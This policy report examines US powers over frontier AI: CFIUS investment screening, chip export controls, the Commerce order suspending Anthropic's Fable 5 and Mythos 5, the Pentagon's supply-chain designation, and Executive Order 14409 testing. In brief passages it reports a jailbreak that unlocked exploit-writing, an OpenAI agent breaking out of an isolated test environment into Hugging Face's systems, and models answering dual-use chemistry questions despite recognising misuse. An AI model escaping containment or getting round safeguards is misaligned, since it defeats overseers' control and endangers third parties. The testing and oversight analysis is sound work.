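The same could easily happen with AI. "The risks associated with frontier AI will not respect national borders," Bailey wrote in the August letter, quoted in *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026). But countries disagree about how much to regulate AI, and the companies that build the most capable models are based in only a few of them. A finance ministry in another country can make its banks keep better backups, but it has no say over when an American or Chinese company releases a model.

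Even in the countries that have such companies, Bailey's request went to officials who seldom control the release of AI models. Finance ministers and central bankers can order a bank to hold more capital or test its systems, but other departments usually deal with AI developers. The United States is a partial exception, since its Treasury helps run Gold Eagle. Elsewhere, a finance minister who agreed with the letter would first have to persuade a colleague in another ministry.

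## Investment screening, export controls and orders to AI companies

The US Treasury chairs the committee that examines foreign purchases of companies that build AI models, but it has no general power over the release of those models. The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips, and the Pentagon can exclude a supplier from its most sensitive systems. Officials can use these powers to stop a sale or take a product off the market within hours, which the financial councils and most sector agencies cannot do.

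### The foreign investment committee

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign takeovers of American businesses. It also reviews certain property deals and some smaller investments in businesses that deal with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). The committee can clear a deal or attach conditions, but only the president can block one.

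CFIUS has nine voting members. Besides the Treasury, they are the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and State, the US Trade Representative and the White House science office. The Director of National Intelligence has no vote but must give the members an assessment of the threat from each buyer. They then judge the risk in three parts:

- *Threat*: does the buyer have the intention and ability to do harm?
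- *Vulnerability*: what could someone exploit in the American business?
- *Consequence*: how much would that damage national security?

If a Canadian pension fund tried to buy a company that stores hospital records, the vulnerability would be high but the threat low, so regulators would probably allow the deal. They might block a buyer with ties to a hostile army from acquiring the same company.

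Companies can file a short declaration, which the committee assesses within 30 days, or a full notice, which starts a 45-day review. The committee can then investigate for another 45 days, after which the president has 15 days to decide. In 2025 the committee cleared 67% of deals in the first stage, according to MLex's *CFIUS annual report says it cleared two-thirds of covered transactions* (2026). That figure leaves out days when the government had no funding. Three funding lapses stopped the clock for more than 120 days in total, according to *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley.

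The committee examined 207 full notices that year and investigated 114 of them (MyChesCo's *CFIUS Handles 347 Filings as Foreign Deal Scrutiny Stays High*). It imposed conditions on 12%, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026).

### Ant Financial and MoneyGram

In January 2017 the Chinese payments company Ant Financial agreed to buy MoneyGram, a Texas company that transfers money for people in about 200 countries. The price later rose to $1.2 billion. The companies filed a notice with CFIUS, failed to get approval in time, and filed again.

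CFIUS does not publish its reasoning, but it is easy to see how the test applied. The Chinese government could put pressure on a Chinese owner. MoneyGram held customers' names, addresses and payment records, and members of Congress pointed out that some of those customers were American soldiers and their families. A foreign intelligence service could use such records to find out who was in debt or where someone lived.

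Ant offered safeguards for the data, but the committee did not accept them. In January 2018 the companies abandoned the deal before President Trump had to block it, and Ant paid MoneyGram a $30 million termination fee. Most refusals end this way, so counting presidential orders understates how many deals the committee stops. Kirkland & Ellis found that the number of abandoned deals rose in 2025.

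Companies do not have to file most deals with CFIUS, but skipping the filing is risky because CFIUS's power to review a deal never expires (HSF Kramer, *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report*, 2026). The Chinese games company Kunlun bought control of the dating app Grindr in 2016 without filing. Three years later, it agreed to sell the app under pressure from CFIUS.

### When a president makes the deal

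The rules matter less when a deal becomes politically important. The Japanese company Nippon Steel offered to buy US Steel in December 2023. The committee couldn't agree on whether the purchase was dangerous, and President Biden blocked it in January 2025, even though Japan is a US ally. Five months later President Trump allowed it. In return, Nippon Steel promised about $11 billion of investment and gave the government a "golden share", which lets the president veto decisions such as closing certain plants.

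The Trump administration has also made economic growth a more explicit aim of investment screening. The Treasury has started a pilot programme that lets trusted investors from allied countries submit information before they have a specific deal, to speed up reviews. The law firm Pillsbury linked a fall in the number of agreements imposing conditions partly to funding lapses, but noted that the fall also fitted the administration's goal of speeding up investment. A fast track makes sense if it frees staff to examine harder cases. There were many of these in 2025, when Chinese investors filed more full notices than investors from any other country.

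### How four departments decide on an export licence

A company that wants to send a controlled chip abroad applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. BIS sends the application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which have 30 days to recommend approval, conditions or refusal.

If the departments disagree, the application goes to a committee of officials, whose chair, from Commerce, decides. A department that objects can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, which decides by majority vote, then to a board of cabinet members and finally to the president. The departments must resolve the dispute or send it to the president within 90 days. The other three departments can outvote Commerce at the assistant-secretary level, so a department that wants to help exporters can't decide alone.

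The End-User Review Committee decides which foreign organisations go on the Entity List, the main American export blacklist (Export Compliance Daily, *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls*, 2025).

BIS can also require a licence without publishing a rule, by notifying a company in an "is-informed" letter that it now needs one for a particular product or customer. According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), BIS sent such letters to the chip maker Nvidia in 2025 about sales to China.

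### Advanced chips for China

In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which governed AI exports worldwide. Close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits on how many they could buy, and China remained largely shut out. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. In May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and stopped enforcing it. Officials said the rule had "stifled American innovation", according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

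Older restrictions on China stayed in place, but the administration began to bargain over them. In April 2025 it told Nvidia to get a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier limits. In July it agreed to grant licences, and in August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the government got 25%.

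In January 2026 the Commerce Department turned the H200 decision into a rule. Officials would consider applications case by case instead of normally refusing them. Exporters had to show that sales to China would not delay American orders, limit those sales to half the volume sold in the United States, and have an independent laboratory test the chips.

The government's share posed a legal problem because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control law forbids fees for licence applications. The administration responded with a 25% tariff on certain imported chips. Chips bound for China are made in Taiwan and sent to the United States for testing, so they incur the tariff when they enter the country.

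The payment does not reduce the security risk, because if an H200 would help the Chinese army, it would help just as much after Nvidia had paid the tariff. The volume limit and the testing requirement are at least related to the purpose of the controls.

The security case for keeping the best chips from China is that computing power limits how many capable models a country can train and run. A buyer's promise to use chips only for civilian work offers little protection, since a model built for such work can turn out to be as good at hacking as Mythos. In March 2025, Anthropic asked the administration to tighten the controls and give BIS more money to enforce them. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want this, because it competes with Chinese AI companies.

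Nvidia argues that a ban on chip sales to China would cost it revenue and give Chinese rivals a market without serious competition. Chinese programmers who build on Nvidia's software also have less reason to help Huawei improve its own. This argument is reasonable in the long run, but it assumes that China will keep buying. Chinese officials have discouraged companies from relying on Nvidia and want domestic replacements, so the sales may only help China get through a shortage. For the most powerful chips, the security case for a ban seems stronger than Nvidia's argument.

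Congress has not settled the question. In addition to the bill on chip sales that came up at the June Senate hearing, the Remote Access Security Act deals with a large gap in the controls. A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent one in a data centre in another country, and BIS has not traditionally treated remote use of cloud software as an export.

### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

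On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that treated remote use of an AI model as an export. It covered Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public with strong safeguards, and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic now needed a licence before letting any foreign person use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

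The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice. By midnight it had disabled both models for everyone, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which included a voluntary review of new models.

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger. According to press reports, another American company had warned senior officials about a *jailbreak* (a way around a model's safeguards) that gave users access to the model's full ability to find software flaws and write exploits (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)).

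*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that Anthropic would comply but thought the order was a misunderstanding. Anthropic described the jailbreak at issue as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, the technique had found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find. It said testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks. Anthropic argued that no company could make a model completely resistant, so applying the same standard would stop nearly every new release.

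Anthropic's account of the evidence is the fullest one public, but the company wanted its product back, and the government may have known things it did not publish. Still, if the demonstration was as Anthropic described it, withdrawing the model everywhere was hard to justify, because an attacker could switch to another model and people using Fable 5 to repair their software lost it overnight.

Anthropic said government officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

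### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions. One lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, wrote in Lawfare that export control law offered at least a plausible basis for the order.

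The second provision is a poor match for an order that covered every foreign person, including people with no obvious connection to Russian military intelligence, such as a Canadian lawyer in Toronto. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce regularly sends is-informed letters about chips for China, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

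Using a model probably doesn't count as an export, either. Under US law, giving a foreigner controlled technology in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer and never sees the model's weights or code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress would hardly need the Remote Access Security Act if BIS already had the power to control remote access.

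Commerce's best reply is based on *distillation*, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This transfers some of the ability without the weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing the models to ordinary software. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from a finished program, but the rules do not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is persuasive as a reading of the current rules, although distillation may be a good reason for Congress to change them.

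### How the suspension ended

On 23 June the technology company Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Three days later Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners, including American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, to use Mythos 5. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit access to its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

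Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026), the company had agreed in exchange to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more with the government. Fable 5 now blocked some cybersecurity questions and passed them to a less capable model. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

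The government got additional safeguards in 18 days, much faster than it could have written a rule. But other developers still did not know what kind of jailbreak would lead to a similar order. OpenAI had received a request rather than an order, though the request would have been hard to refuse two weeks after Anthropic lost its newest products. The customer that sued regained access to the model about a week after filing, long before a court would normally decide such a case.

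### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The Pentagon had already used a different power against Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

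On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. He threatened otherwise to designate the company a supply-chain risk or to compel it under the Defense Production Act. These threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

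Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with the company. The formal supply chain risk designation followed in early March. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that Congress passed the older law in 2010 out of concern that the global technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system to spy on or disrupt it. A typical case would be a foreign supplier hiding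 a back door in a router.

Before excluding a supplier, the defense secretary has to consult officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The Pentagon based its case on a four-page memorandum, which warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. But Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government offered no contrary evidence. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the memorandum's author emailed Anthropic about the contract talks to say "we are very close here".

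On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had given the company no fair chance to respond. The Pentagon also admitted procedural errors. Lin blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

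A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The judges ruled two to one that Hegseth's designation was reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

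The Pentagon's position does not depend on sabotage, because a model trained to avoid certain tasks might refuse one at a critical moment even if its maker has no access to it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker reason to apply a label that Congress created with saboteurs in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling increased uncertainty for government contractors. A supplier may now worry that insisting on a contract term could get it designated.

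### What courts and Congress can check

A company's chance of getting help from a court depends heavily on which power the government uses.

| Power | Who decides | What a court can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a foreign investment | The president | Whether the company got fair treatment, but not the president's findings |
| Requiring an export licence | Commerce | Whether Commerce exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, but usually not whether its reasons were good |
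| Designating a supply-chain risk | The defense secretary | Legal powers, procedure, reasons and constitutional rights |

A 2014 ruling set the limit on the government's power in investment cases. President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The court could not review his judgement of the risk, but it held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. Export controls leave a company with less protection than a supply-chain designation does, although the June order did far more immediate damage to Anthropic's customers.

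Congress can change any of these laws, withhold funding or hold hearings, but the administration has been quicker to find new uses for old laws than Congress has been to use those powers. Hegseth wrote to congressional committees about the designation but did not mention in his letters which milder measures he had considered. In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggested that lawmakers compare the voluntary review of new models with the order to Anthropic, and consider whether to make testing compulsory.

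In ordinary cases, these bodies mostly follow set rules when they weigh security against economic aims. CFIUS applies its test to hundreds of filings a year, and four departments have a say on a disputed chip licence. Officials bargain instead when a case involves enough money or attracts the president's attention, as with US Steel, the H200 chip and Anthropic. Bargaining can produce useful conditions quickly, but it also lets officials trade a security concern for something unrelated, such as a share of revenue.

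Commerce could make its power over AI models more predictable without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials have identified the technical features that worry them, BIS could publish a control for models with those features. Developers would then know before a release whether the government expected them to apply for a licence, although the control would not settle whether using a model is an export.

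## Testing AI models before release: Executive Order 14409 and the White House task force

Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June 2026, gives the government a milder way to deal with dangerous models than the export order against Anthropic. AI developers can let the government examine the models that are best at hacking before outside partners get them. Developers may decline, but the NSA uses a secret test to decide which models the order covers.

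### Testing at the Commerce Department

Federal testing of unreleased models began in 2024 at the AI Safety Institute, a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the institute that August. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and both companies renegotiated their agreements to suit its new instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

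Developers can give CAISI a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. A released model's safeguards may stop it from writing an exploit that it could otherwise write, and a jailbreak could then give anyone access to that ability. Testers who see only the released version may underestimate what the model can do.

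NIST's staff are skilled at measurement, but few of them are experts on nerve agents or nuclear materials. So in November 2024 the institute set up the TRAINS task force (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), with specialists from the defence, energy, health and homeland security departments. A chemist from a national laboratory, for example, can judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon. Under the 2026 agreements, evaluators from across the government can still take part through TRAINS, so a developer can get expertise from several offices by dealing with one.

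One product of this work is a chemistry test from October 2026, which Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI, developed with the institute. By then the institute had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The test has 600 questions whose answers could serve a good or a bad purpose, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models, which typically got about half the answers right. The best got about two-thirds. Even when models recognised that somebody could misuse an answer, they usually gave it. They were also no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

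Despite this experience, CAISI did not get to run the new scheme. In May, spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test models, and the White House's plans seemed to favour the spy agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). At the end of June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings, according to the Office of Senator Budd (2026).

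### Why the Treasury shares the lead

The Treasury got involved because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was worried about threats to payment systems. In April, Bessent met Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, and the heads of the largest banks to discuss Mythos. Over the next few months, Bessent steered the administration away from its hands-off approach and helped shape the order, according to Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*.

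This led to friction with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that Bessent was alarmed by the slow progress and that the White House had just delayed the order again. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Trump eventually signed a version with up to 30 days of voluntary testing.

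The signed order made the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly responsible for the scheme. They must consult NIST, the White House chief of staff and the president's science adviser.

Supporters of Bessent's role point to his good relations with business. An unnamed source told Axios that companies and infrastructure operators trusted the secretary as "a sober actor". Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The Brennan Center, a legal think tank, objected that the Treasury knows about threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead a government-wide response to AI. This is a fair criticism of the Treasury as an overall leader, but it matters less for testing because the order leaves the most technical decision to the NSA.

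### The order step by step

In section 1 of the order, Trump promised not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" but accepted that advanced AI raises security questions that agencies have to handle together. The testing scheme is in section 3. The text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) sets out five steps:

1. **Benchmark.** The three lead agencies develop a classified way to measure how good a model is at hacking, and a threshold for concern. They share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
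2. **Designation.** The NSA director decides whether a model is a *covered frontier model*, meaning that its cyber abilities pass the threshold. The director consults Cairncross, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The Treasury is not on this list.
3. **Early question.** A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is likely to be covered.
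4. **Access.** The developer can let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other *trusted partners*.
5. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose who gets early access, with the aim of making critical infrastructure safer.

Suppose a company plans to release a new model to selected banks and software makers on 1 March and to the public on 1 April. Government testers could have access from 30 January. During March, the banks could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before criminals had an equally capable one. The Council on Foreign Relations described the order as an attempt to give defenders this kind of head start.

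The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could offer a week and still take part. The order does not specify what happens if the test results alarm officials. They can ask the company to wait or add safeguards, but section 3 gives them no power to require either.

Under its last part, section 3 gives officials no permission to create a compulsory licence for new models. That limit applies only to section 3, so they remained free to use other laws. The administration could therefore promise not to license models and then, within two weeks, require Anthropic to get an export licence for two of them.

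### What was in place after the deadline

The agencies had until 1 August to finish. A White House official said the framework for companies was complete on time but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order requires secrecy for the benchmark but not for the framework, so outsiders had expected to read it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

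On 4 August officials went through the final version with industry. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that met the administration, and that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that people at the companies were partly relying on memory, because officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document. They still had questions about how to contact the government and who would review their models, and one source summed up the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean".

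The White House also told developers that the scheme would not include *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and modify.

No developer had publicly joined the programme by late August. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference on 27 August that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to many companies, but he did not name them. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that his remarks did not show whether the programme was fully running or whether companies had begun to provide models through it. The NSA can also get access to a model in other ways, such as paying for it like any other customer.

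OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June is the closest thing to a public example, although it came before the framework was finished. The company showed the government its plans and the model's abilities beforehand, and told officials which partners would get access. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release. These steps resembled those in the order and delayed the public launch by about two weeks.

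The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and it remained secret in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction would affect Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests models.

### NSPM-11 and the NSA's two roles

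Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum on how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should use AI themselves. It replaced a Biden memorandum on the same subject. Several of its provisions affect testing, according to the text in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026):

- Agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to change their purchasing so that they could quickly get the most advanced models from several suppliers.
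- Contracts or other measures must ensure that no company can disable a model the government depends on, or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.
- The NSA and other agencies are to help willing AI companies protect their models from theft and distillation. They can share intelligence about threats, run joint attack exercises and help vet staff.
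- The Pentagon, through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security.

The memorandum defines good performance more broadly than the order does. Models that agencies use must be reliable and controllable, so a model that is bad at hacking but makes dangerous mistakes should fail. But this protects only the government's own systems, so a hospital that buys the same model gets no comparable check.

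NSPM-11 also makes the NSA an eager customer for the models it is supposed to assess. According to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, the agency has used Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. If a new model proved very good at this during its 30 days, the NSA would have reason both to worry about its release and to want it for its own operations. The framework is supposed to limit what the government may do with a model during that period, but it is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits are strict.

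### Whether the scheme is voluntary

Some critics object that developers can avoid the tests, while others object that developers have no way to avoid them. The Congressional Research Service warned that the testing could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. The exclusion of open-weight models is a large gap of this kind. A company can withdraw or repair a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Those people can also remove the model's safeguards. Testing before release is therefore more important for a capable open-weight model than for a closed one.

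Cairncross said in August that the administration wanted American open models to become the world's first choice, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Small companies and universities often can afford only open models, and Chinese developers offer cheap, capable ones. These are good reasons to encourage open models, but not to skip testing the strongest ones first.

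Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, made the opposite complaint in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argued that no company could feel free to refuse after the administration took Anthropic's models off the market. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited launch of GPT-5.6 "bad news" but went along with it. Conner also feared favouritism, for example that an administration could secretly give one party's national committee early access before an election and refuse the other's.

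That example is hypothetical, and Conner accepted that the government might sometimes need to restrict a model. But the main criticism is right, because a voluntary scheme works only if refusing has no hidden penalty. Conner wanted Congress to write a law allowing temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and a right to go to court. A compulsory scheme of that kind might protect companies better than the present voluntary one.

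Designation is not voluntary, even formally. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, pointed out that the NSA applies the label through a test that a company "can't see or contest", according to Breaking Defense (2026). The company has a choice only when the government asks for access.

### The secret threshold

There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. If the questions were published, developers could train their models on them, and the scores would then measure memory rather than ability. Max Fenkell of Scale made this point about the chemistry test, whose questions the company has also kept secret. A published hacking test might also reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about.

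Keeping the threshold secret is harder to justify. The government could announce, for example, that it will cover any model that can take over a simulated company network without help, much as schools publish the syllabus and the pass mark but not the exam questions. A company could then estimate months before a launch whether its model would be covered.

President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump later revoked, required developers to report safety test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. This threshold was public, so any company could work out whether the rule applied to it, but the amount of computing is only a rough guide to how well a model can hack. A direct test of ability is a better measure, and the government could keep that test while explaining more about what it covers.

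### One agency and one kind of danger

The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, criticised the concentration of power in the NSA. In the group's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argued that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and that no outside expert is in a position to catch mistakes. The Treasury and CISA formally share the work of designing the benchmark, but they would probably find it hard to challenge the NSA on hacking.

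The benchmark could err in either direction, and nobody outside the government could point out the mistake. If it leaned too heavily on attacking ordinary office software, for example, a model that is especially good at breaking into industrial controls might fall below the threshold. If it counted tasks that many older models can do, harmless releases would face delays.

Liu proposed bringing in federally funded research and development centres, which outside organisations run for the government. They include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the AI developers. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff. The centres would assess the evidence, and federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when approving cloud services for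 government use.

This would help with technical mistakes but less with political pressure, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds several of the centres. A second assessor would also have to hurry if the NSA needed three weeks of a 30-day review. The centres could avoid this by checking the benchmark between releases instead of checking every model.

Liu also wanted NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A small company that makes control software for water pumps could then check whether it qualified, and a party committee would find it much harder to qualify. This seems the easiest proposal to adopt, since the criteria need not reveal anything about the classified tests.

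The order also covers only hacking. A model that could help somebody make a nerve agent, but was mediocre at finding software flaws, would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI can test for such dangers under its own agreements with developers, as its chemistry work shows. But that testing has no threshold that triggers White House involvement, and nobody has to report CAISI's findings to the NSA.

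Accidents can also happen during development, before the 30 days begin, and a review just before release cannot prevent them. In July an OpenAI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had loosened the model's safeguards to test its hacking ability in a supposedly isolated environment. According to Axios, the framework gives companies no process for reporting such incidents publicly. A duty to report them would let other companies learn from them.

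### The administration's case

Cairncross, the cyber director, defended the voluntary approach at a security conference in August, arguing that regulation would harm the industry and that any rule "would be obsolete 48 hours after" the government finished making it. Cairncross wanted a flexible structure that lets officials and companies share information and respond quickly when something goes wrong.

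Experience supports part of the case for voluntary testing. CAISI completed its evaluations without the power to demand models, and five leading developers signed agreements with it. Companies that cooperate willingly may also explain how a model works and where their own tests failed, while a company under a legal duty might hand over only the minimum. The government drew up the framework in 60 days, much faster than Congress usually passes a law.

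The 48-hour argument is a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute, but a weaker reason to oppose a short law that requires developers to give access to their models and lets an expert agency update the tests. Electricity reliability standards work roughly this way, with engineers writing the details.

The administration has continued to rely on promises. At the end of September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after their leaders met Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and stronger internal controls. Audits would be useful, especially if they covered what happens while a company is still testing a model.

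### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, a few days after that meeting, Trump announced on social media a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI. The force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. He once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which gave him a seat on the Financial Stability Oversight Council. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, would also lead it. Other members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are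 also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

The task force is supposed to keep America ahead in AI and protect the public's interests. It will also coordinate how the federal government deals with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. It is expected to report within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027.

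The task force includes a wider mix of people than the order brought together. Ferguson's agency deals with fraud and unfair business practices, which the NSA's benchmark does not cover. Kupor's office could help with hiring, since every agency that tests models needs specialists, and AI companies pay them far more. NSPM-11 had already directed that office to start work on a reserve of outside AI experts whom the government can call on.

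Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA is missing from the task force. This is especially odd because CISA is one of the three agencies in charge of testing under the June order. The task force could still ask CISA for help without making it a member. But CISA may then hear about a plan only after the members have agreed on it, when it is awkward to explain that small water companies can't carry it out.

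### What a temporary task force can do

A task force can settle disputes between departments. The Treasury argued with the national cyber director over the order, and spy agencies argued with Commerce over testing. The order then put three agencies jointly in charge, none of which can overrule the others. A group that answers directly to the president can get a decision within days, and it has less reason than a permanent agency to protect its own budget and staff. It could recommend moving all testing to one office, which an agency that would lose the work is unlikely to suggest.

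The task force can also start quickly and consider issues as different as military purchases, consumer fraud and power stations together. Congress would need months or years to create a new agency, and most existing agencies don't have the legal authority to cover all of these. A reporting deadline helps too, because members have to agree on something by then.

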